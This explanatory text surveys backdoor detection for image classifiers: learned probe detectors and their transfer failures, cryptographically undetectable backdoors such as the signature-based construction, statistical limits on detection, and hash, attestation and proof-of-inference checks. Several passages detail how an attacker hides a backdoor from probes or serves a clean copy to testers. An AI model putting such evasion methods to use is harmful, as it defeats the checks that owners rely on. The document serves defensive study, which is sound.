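Here f_n(z) is the list of scores that the nth model gives to image z, and c_n records whether that model has a backdoor. The program's training examples are whole models. Once it has learned the images, the tester needs only black-box access to the suspect model's scores, and a check takes about 20 milliseconds or less.

With ten learned images, the AUROC was 1.00 for digit and CIFAR-10 models, 0.90 and 0.96 for two designs of traffic-sign classifier, and 0.92 for Tiny ImageNet. The tests used triggers absent from the training models. Kolouri and colleagues also tried random noise images, learning only the rule h. One noise image gave an AUROC of 0.94 on digits. On the other datasets it gave 0.56 to 0.62, not much better than guessing, so choosing the images well matters most on these harder tasks.

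Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) works in a similar way. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes training 2,048 clean models and 2,048 with backdoors, with the trigger's shape, position, pattern and transparency varied at random. The tester needs only a small set of clean data, which in these experiments was 2% of the size of the original training set. Ten probes start as random noise, and training adjusts them together with the rule that separates clean models from backdoored ones. The average AUROC was 0.97 across image, speech, text and electricity-use data. Preparation took about 14 hours for digit models, which each take only 12 seconds to train.

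The authority tests whether a model is unusually far from clean ones, while the two methods use learned detectors to check whether it resembles the backdoored models they were trained on. Kolouri and colleagues suspect that each learned image becomes a collection of many possible triggers, one of which may activate the suspect model's backdoor. If so, the images should work less well on triggers that look different from those in the training models. On traffic signs, changing only the trigger's size from 7 by 7 pixels to 5 by 5 left an AUROC of 0.83, and the reverse change left 0.80.

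Semantic backdoors are harder to detect because they have no trigger pattern to collect. In the mixed test with imitators, Universal Litmus Patterns had a J of 0.28, or 32 correct verdicts out of 50. The comparison isn't quite fair, as the method was trained on only 180 models instead of a thousand or more.

### How well learned probes transfer

Xu and colleagues report that MNTD transfers well to new attacks. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.89 to 0.98 for triggers with unfamiliar shapes and 0.99 for backdoors that shift each class to the next one. Later researchers got worse results with it. In the main benchmark that Mirzaei and colleagues used for TRODO, MNTD classified 58% of models correctly when the backdoors had one target and 24% when they had many.

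The second figure is hard to interpret. A figure this low means MNTD, like Neural Cleanse on the same benchmark, wrongly flagged more than half of the clean models. Accuracy also depends on the threshold, but AUROC doesn't, so a badly chosen threshold may explain part of the conflict.

A new network design seems to be at least as big a problem as a new attack. In *ArcGen*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained both detectors on models of three designs, then tested them on models of those three designs and three others. The table gives the average AUROC over each group of designs for backdoors triggered by a patch.

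| Method | Digits, known designs | Digits, new designs | Traffic signs, known designs | Traffic signs, new designs | CIFAR-10, known designs | CIFAR-10, new designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Universal Litmus Patterns | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| ArcGen | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

On traffic signs and CIFAR-10, the two older methods performed close to chance when the model's design was new to them. Yang and colleagues found that models of different designs give clearly different outputs for the same probes, and a rule learned from one group of outputs doesn't fit another. Their method, ArcGen, adds layers that process the outputs before the decision and trains those layers to hide the model's design.

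One experiment tested MNTD on a new attack, whose trigger was a pattern of faint stripes across a digit, using both known and new model designs. MNTD had an AUROC of 0.98 and 0.93 on two known designs but only 0.69 to 0.82 on three new ones, so the unfamiliar designs lowered its AUROC more than the unfamiliar trigger did.

A tester can widen the range by training on more kinds of backdoor and more designs, but this takes more computation. *Prompting the Unseen* (2024) makes the same criticism of MNTD, which needs examples of varied backdoors, and offers an alternative that needs about 20 reference models. The authority mostly avoids the problem of new designs because it specifies the design and trains its reference models to match.

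### Cost

Berta and colleagues estimate that their method takes about a hundred times as much computing as training a single model. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. The lighter adversarial training takes three extra steps for every normal one, so each of the 28 models needs about four times the usual computing, which makes the total about 112 times that of a single model.

Training a hundred reference models may be acceptable for a ten-class classifier of small pictures. For a large commercial model it would often be too expensive, and a customer who can afford a hundred training runs has little reason to outsource one. The authority is better placed because it can choose a small task and use the same reference models to test many suppliers, as long as the task stays secret. But it can't check a model trained on a supplier's private data, because it couldn't train the reference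 models without that data.

In *Lie Detector*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) suggest a comparison that needs two models instead of 28, for customers who can't train models themselves. The customer orders the same model from two independent suppliers and searches for a trigger that makes the two respond as differently as possible. A further check measures how sensitive the model is to fine-tuning, and is meant to separate real backdoors from ordinary adversarial changes. The method searches for a pattern pasted over part of the picture, so it is not designed for semantic backdoors.

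### Small samples and selected settings

Most of the J values come from only 28 models, so they are uncertain. At the 95% confidence level, a perfect J of 1.00 is compatible with a true value as low as 0.80, and a J of 0.86 with one as low as 0.58. The difference between 0.86 and 1.00 comes from two models, so the small differences between kinds of input in the table may well be due to chance.

The choice of settings also makes some of the results look better than they should. Five kinds of input, five ways of comparing answers and four ways of combining them give 100 possible versions of the test. Berta and colleagues tried them all on the models in the first four columns of the table, then settled on the cosine distance and the standard deviation. They did not use the dog-breed and face models to make that choice, and test images did much worse on those models. Those tasks may be harder,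 and results were good on the other network designs, which were also not used to choose the settings. But an authority with a new task should not count on a J near 1.

More reference models wouldn't necessarily help. When the researchers varied the number of each kind from 2 to 40, performance improved noticeably only at the low end of that range. The authority could still use extra models to estimate the error rates, as long as it kept them out of the calibration.

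### False alarms from a different training run

The score measures only how far a model is from the clean ones, so anything that makes a model unusual can raise it. A supplier might stop the training early to save money, or carelessly use the wrong settings. Berta and colleagues acknowledge that their method could easily flag such a model, but add that the customer is worse off in these cases too, so detecting them isn't necessarily a flaw.

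A large distance from the freshly trained models can show that the supplier broke the agreement, but it is not enough to accuse the supplier of planting a backdoor. Before making that accusation, the authority could train a few clean models with likely shortcuts, such as half the agreed training time, and see whether they score as high as the suspect. It could also look at the inverted images, because images for "horse" that look like fruit would be more direct evidence of a backdoor than a large distance.

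As with TRODO, some honest suppliers will trigger alarms by chance, and these false alarms will outnumber the correct ones when backdoors are rare. If one supplier in 100 plants a backdoor and the test misclassifies one in 14 clean models and one in 14 backdoored ones, only about 12% of its alarms will be correct. Youden's J weights the two error rates equally, however rare backdoors are. Berta and colleagues point out that the authority can replace it with a measure that suits its priorities, and one that penalises false alarms more heavily would lead to a higher threshold. But 14 clean models are too few to tell whether that threshold wrongly flags one honest supplier in 50 or one in 500.

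## What probe tests cannot rule out

More reference models or probes would make these estimates more precise, but no finite set of probes can show how a classifier labels an image the tester hasn't tried. Any conclusion about untested images depends on an assumption about how the attacker's images relate to the probes.

### What an unchanged set of labels establishes

Suppose the lock company sends n randomly chosen photographs of strangers and every label matches the record. If the true change rate for such photographs is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still gives this result a 5% chance is

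p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. With 95% confidence, the change rate is therefore below about 3% after 100 unchanged probes and below 0.3% after 1,000.

This limit applies only to pictures drawn in the same way as the probes, and an attacker chooses pictures deliberately. The attacker can send someone who triggers the backdoor to the door. If the backdoor responds to one stranger in a million, the company would have to test about 3 million strangers' photographs for a 95% chance of including someone who triggers it.

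An added pattern can be even rarer. Suppose the trigger is a particular arrangement of 16 black and white pixels in one corner. A random-pixel image has a 1 in 65,536 chance of containing it, so a tester needs about 196,000 such images for a 95% chance that at least one contains the trigger. With a 64-pixel trigger, the tester needs more than 10^19 images.

Most successful probe tests detect the side effects of planting the backdoor, so they don't depend on a probe containing the trigger. When an attacker can avoid those side effects, coverage becomes a serious problem, because the probes may not include the trigger.

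### A backdoor without side effects

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to plant a backdoor that probe tests can miss. In the simplest version, the attacker adds a small second network beside the original, which is left unchanged. The second network divides the numbers in the input into n groups and checks each group against a secret bit. For a picture, the secret bit might specify whether the pixel values in a group must add up to an odd or an even number. If every group matches, the second network overrides the original network's answer. Otherwise, the original answer stands.

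A picture chosen without knowledge of the secret matches it with probability 2^−n. An attacker who knows the secret can make any picture match by changing at most n values, plus one more to select the answer. For example, the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture could form 64 groups of 48, so n would be 64 and the attacker would change at most 65 values by one brightness step each. A tester without the secret who sent a million probes per second for a year would have about a 1 in 585,000 chance of activating the backdoor.

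Anyone who reads this network's weights can find the secret and use it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the secret bits with a digital signature scheme, which computers also use to check who issued a software update. A private key produces signatures and a public key checks them. The altered classifier contains only the public key. It treats one part of the picture as a message and another part as a signature, and overrides its normal answer only if the signature is valid.

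Their theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that a computer can calculate quickly but can't quickly reverse. Under that assumption, an attacker can add such a backdoor to any classifier, and any efficient tester who queries both the original and the altered version has only a negligible probability of finding an input on which they differ. "Efficient" means that the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the signature's length. "Negligible" means that the probability shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. The theorem holds because a tester who found such an input would have forged a signature.

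Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. If they don't exist, secure digital signatures don't either.

### Why recorded answers don't help

A test that compares the deployed model's answers with the original's recorded answers can detect tampering only by finding an input on which the two models differ, so the theorem applies whatever probes the test uses. Unfamiliar faces, random noise and images to which the model gives ten classes about equal probability would get the same labels and probabilities as before. Probes designed to be sensitive to small changes in the weights would also fail, because the tampering leaves the original weights unchanged.

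Under the theorem, even a tester with white-box access can't efficiently find a picture that activates the backdoor, but that tester may still see that the network contains a signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the checker. They show that it can fit into four layers, so it need not make a deep network any deeper, but it still adds neurons and connections. Comparing the file with the approved one would reveal the checker immediately.

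The attacker also has to add to the network's structure or find room for the checker in the existing one, which takes more than adjusting a few weights. The signed picture has to reach the classifier with its pixel values intact, which a camera would normally prevent, although Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using error-correcting codes to make the backdoor tolerate some noise.

### Backdoors that survive an inspection of the weights

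The same paper describes another kind of backdoor, for networks with one hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed while training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker draws the random weights from a distribution that hides a secret direction, then trains the output layer normally. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting network from one without the backdoor, even given all the weights and the training data.

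This is a problem for tests of soundness. Counting classes, pushing images towards a class and measuring the distance from freshly trained models are all efficient algorithms, so for these networks they would give the same results with and without the backdoor. It is a smaller problem for someone who only wants to know whether an approved model has changed, because replacing that model with one built from different random weights would probably change many of the recorded outputs.

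Later work covers more realistic networks, though each result has its own restrictions:

- *Networks with hidden workings.* *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers models that even an honest developer would scramble with a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation. That technique is still far too slow for practical use.
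- *Deep networks with a random first layer.* Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, plant a backdoor that even unlimited computing power could barely distinguish from chance. The first layer must be random, fixed and much smaller than the input. The secret lets the attacker change a picture greatly while hardly changing the network's output, which is the reverse of the usual adversarial change.
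- *Ordinary pre-trained classifiers.* Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, add a small structured change to a classifier's last layers and cover it with random noise. They prove that it is hard to distinguish from the same classifier with noise alone.

Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions. Someone without the secret can efficiently find adversarial changes that work better than the backdoor, so the secret gives its owner no real advantage.

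Choudhary and colleagues' backdoor worked on at least 93% of CIFAR-10 pictures with the trigger, but accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the network and dataset. If the tester had recorded the original classifier's answers, about 305 ordinary probes would have a 99% chance of detecting the change, even with a fall of 1.5 points. The proof doesn't contradict this, because it compares the backdoored model with a noisy version, not the original. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the idea to other modern networks, but the claim that detection is hard there is a conjecture.

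Several of these proofs depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic shared new quantum algorithms for some of these problems. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the attack works in theory on lattices with extra algebraic structure, but Anthropic found no improved attack on unstructured ones. The 2022 lattice proof uses arbitrary lattices, so the attack doesn't undermine it. The signature backdoor needs only one-way functions.

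### Detection as a statistical test

Cryptographic proofs show limits on what a tester can do in a reasonable time. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) find a limit that holds even with unlimited time. In their set-up, there is a 50% chance that an attacker has replaced a share γ of the N training examples with poisoned ones. The detector gets the trained model and some extra clean examples, and must decide whether the training data was poisoned, a decision that guessing would get wrong half the time.

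A universal detector must keep its error rate at or below α for every clean distribution and every attack, as long as the poisoned examples differ enough from the clean ones. Pichler and colleagues require the total variation distance between the two distributions to be at least 1 − β. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.

They then make the task easier by giving the detector the whole training set and an exact description of the clean distribution. A probe test learns about poisoning only through the model, and the model learned it from the training set. So if the better-informed detector fails, the probe test must fail too. For a large number |X| of possible examples, the detector needs at least about

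N ≈ √( β · |X| · ln(1/(2α)) )

training examples. If |X| is infinite, no number is enough, and for any detector there is some combination of clean data and attack against which it does no better than guessing.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean examples are spread evenly over all the possibilities, while poisoned ones come from a secret subset containing a fraction β of those possibilities. Every poisoned example could also have been a clean one, so no single example is suspicious. The only evidence of poisoning is that examples repeat sooner than clean ones would. As with shared birthdays in a group, repeats become likely once the number of examples approaches the square root of the number of possibilities.

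With α at 10% and β at 0.1%, the minimum number of training images is about 10^942 for handwritten digits and 10^3697 for CIFAR-10, which has only 60,000 images. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the minimum is about 60 examples. Pichler and colleagues also prove that universal detection is possible when the number of possible examples is small enough. With ten possible examples and a tenth of the data poisoned, their formula shows that about 26,500 training examples are enough to guarantee a detector with an error rate of 10%.

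The numbers for images are enormous because the detector is required to work in every conceivable case. Real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and real attacks follow patterns. Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors can work in specific situations. They conclude that a detector has to rely on assumptions about the data or the attack, and that its designers should expect attackers to know those assumptions.

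They illustrate this with a toy detector that looks at the training data along only one direction. An attacker who knows the direction replaces half of 150 examples and shifts them so that the values along that direction keep their usual distribution. The classifier's decision boundary moves, but the detector's statistical test finds nothing unusual (p = 0.24).

### The connection with OOD detection

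A detector that has the training set and some clean examples has to determine whether the training set as a whole is out-of-distribution (OOD). Pichler and colleagues show that this detector can do almost as well as one that is given both the clean and the poisoned distribution if and only if OOD detection is learnable for the distributions in question. Learnable means that, with enough clean examples, the error of OOD detection gets as close as one likes to the best possible.

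The theorem doesn't imply that out-of-distribution pictures make good probes. It concerns whether the training data are unusual, whereas a probe test sends unusual pictures to a finished model. Applying the theorem also requires the training set, which the buyer of a finished model usually doesn't have.

### Checking each picture as it arrives

Undetectable backdoors exist, so Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study an easier task in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. Their defender only has to decide whether one particular input is the trigger, rather than judge the model in advance.

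The detection task can be defined as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a classifier with two possible answers, and an input is then picked at random as the trigger. The attacker must change the classifier's answer on the trigger while changing its answers on at most a share ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original classifier with a random input or the altered classifier with the trigger, and must tell which. If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender could not tell the original classifier from the altered one.

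To check a suspicious input, the defender trains several new models, each on a random sample of inputs labelled by the suspect classifier. Each sample is small enough that it probably contains none of the altered inputs, so the new models learn the original behaviour. If most of them classify the suspicious input differently from the suspect classifier, the defender rejects the input.

Another defence checks each input for the trigger as it arrives. Let ε be the probability that a random input contains the trigger. With unlimited computing, the best error rate this defence can achieve is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the available classifiers are. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible combination. If it is one million, ε has to be far below one in a million for the defence to be reliable. A rarer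 trigger is therefore easier to detect when it arrives, although it is harder to find with probes.

The defence runs efficiently for any class of classifiers that can be learned efficiently. For decision trees, an even faster check works when inputs are uniformly random, because a rare trigger must lie on an unusually deep branch. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for general circuits of moderate size, assuming one-way functions and obfuscation are possible. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so the same limit applies to them in the worst case. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who chooses a specific trigger, such as a burglar's own face.

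Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that, for some tasks, a user can weaken or remove a backdoor by querying the model, without finding out whether there was one. The method depends on a known mathematical regularity in the correct answers, which a list of faces and names is unlikely to have.

### How much this matters for ordinary attacks

The theorems show what a skilled attacker could do, but not that typical backdoors are so well hidden. Most attacks in the experiments described earlier trained the network to recognise a trigger alongside its normal task. This left traces that probes often detected, though less often when the attacker knew the detector.

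The signature backdoor should still be taken seriously, because its inventors suggest that it is simple enough to be a practical attack. An intruder who controls all the software on a lock doesn't have to build the signature checker out of neurons, because a few lines of ordinary code in front of the classifier would work as well. Unchanged labels are therefore good evidence against unapproved compression or a standard backdoor, but poor evidence against tampering by someone with cryptographic knowledge and full control of the device.

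A host who recognises the probes can answer them with an untouched copy of the model and use the altered one for everything else, so the tester should keep the probes secret and replace them after use. Unfamiliar images are easier to spot as probes, because random noise and teapots stand out among the faces that a face-recognition lock normally receives.

### Hashes and attestation

A tester with access to the model file can check more directly whether it has changed. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same number. The company records the hash of the approved file and later compares it with the hash of the file on the lock. This takes seconds even for a network as large as VGG16. The comparison would detect quantization,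 a single flipped bit and the signature backdoor equally well, provided the hash covers the network's structure and the surrounding software as well as the weights.

The hash has to be calculated on the device, and a compromised lock can return the number on record when the company asks for its hash. Hardware attestation is meant to solve this. A protected part of the chip hashes what the device loads and signs the result with a key that the rest of the device can't read. The company checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key.

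Attestation requires locks with a suitable chip, and the company has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The measurement must also include the model, because a chip that hashes only the operating system would miss a change to the weights. A measurement made at startup can miss later changes in memory, such as flipped bits.

### Proofs of inference

With cryptographic proofs of inference, the owner doesn't need to trust the device. The owner first publishes a commitment to the approved model, which fixes the weights without revealing them. The device then returns each answer with a proof that the committed model gives that answer for that input. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains that in one such system, zkCNN, nobody should be able to produce a valid proof for an answer that differs from the committed model's. zkCNN also offers a proof of a model's accuracy, but its designers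 don't define what security means for that proof, so what it guarantees is less clear.

By 2025, these proofs worked for realistic networks. *ZKTorch* (2025) could produce them on a single server for every model in the edge-device part of MLPerf, a standard industry benchmark. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) applied them to a small image classifier that detects faked pictures. Checking a proof took less than a second, but producing one took far longer than the few milliseconds the classifier takes to classify an image, and the device had to store a 1.32-gigabyte key. A door lock is unlikely to have that much memory or computing power to spare. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that producing a proof still takes orders of magnitude longer than running the model.

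Checking only samples of the calculation takes less computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the device commits to the output of every neuron, and the tester asks to see a few of them. According to the survey, this adds only milliseconds, but security against a device that invents the whole record is still an open problem. The approach also relies on the observation that models with sufficiently different outputs have different internal activity. This gives little protection against a well-hidden backdoor, which changes almost no outputs.

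| Check | What the tester needs | What a pass shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded answers | Queries and a record from a trusted copy | The answers to these probes match | Other answers may have changed |
| Hash of the model | Direct access to the file | The file is the approved one | A compromised device can report a false hash |
| Hardware attestation | A chip that signs its measurements | The device loaded the approved file | Trust in the chip, and changes after loading |
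| Proof of inference | A commitment and a proof for each answer | The approved model gave this answer | Producing the proof is slow |

### An approved model can still have a backdoor

All four checks compare the deployed model with an approved one, so they cannot detect a backdoor that was already present at approval. If such a backdoor made the model label the burglar "Anna", a proof of inference would confirm only that the approved model produced that label.

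Some proofs concern what a model does instead of which model it is. *Certified but Private* (2026) describes a way to prove bounds on a network's outputs without revealing its weights. Such bounds can cover every picture within a small distance of a given one, which no finite set of probes can do. They could therefore rule out a trigger that changes each pixel only slightly, but not a visible sticker or a photograph of fruit. The proofs are also slow. For a digit-recognition network with three layers of 20 neurons, a proof took 45 seconds, while the calculations outside the cryptography took about a hundredth of a second.

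A supplier could also prove that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) warn that this isn't enough if the supplier chooses the random numbers used in training, because their white-box backdoors require tampering only with those numbers. The customer would have to provide the numbers or get proof that they were random. Producing a proof of training takes considerably more computation than the training itself, and it helps only a customer who already knows how to train the model and needs someone else's computers. If the agreed data contain poisoned pictures, the supplier can prove that it followed every instruction and still deliver a model with a backdoor.
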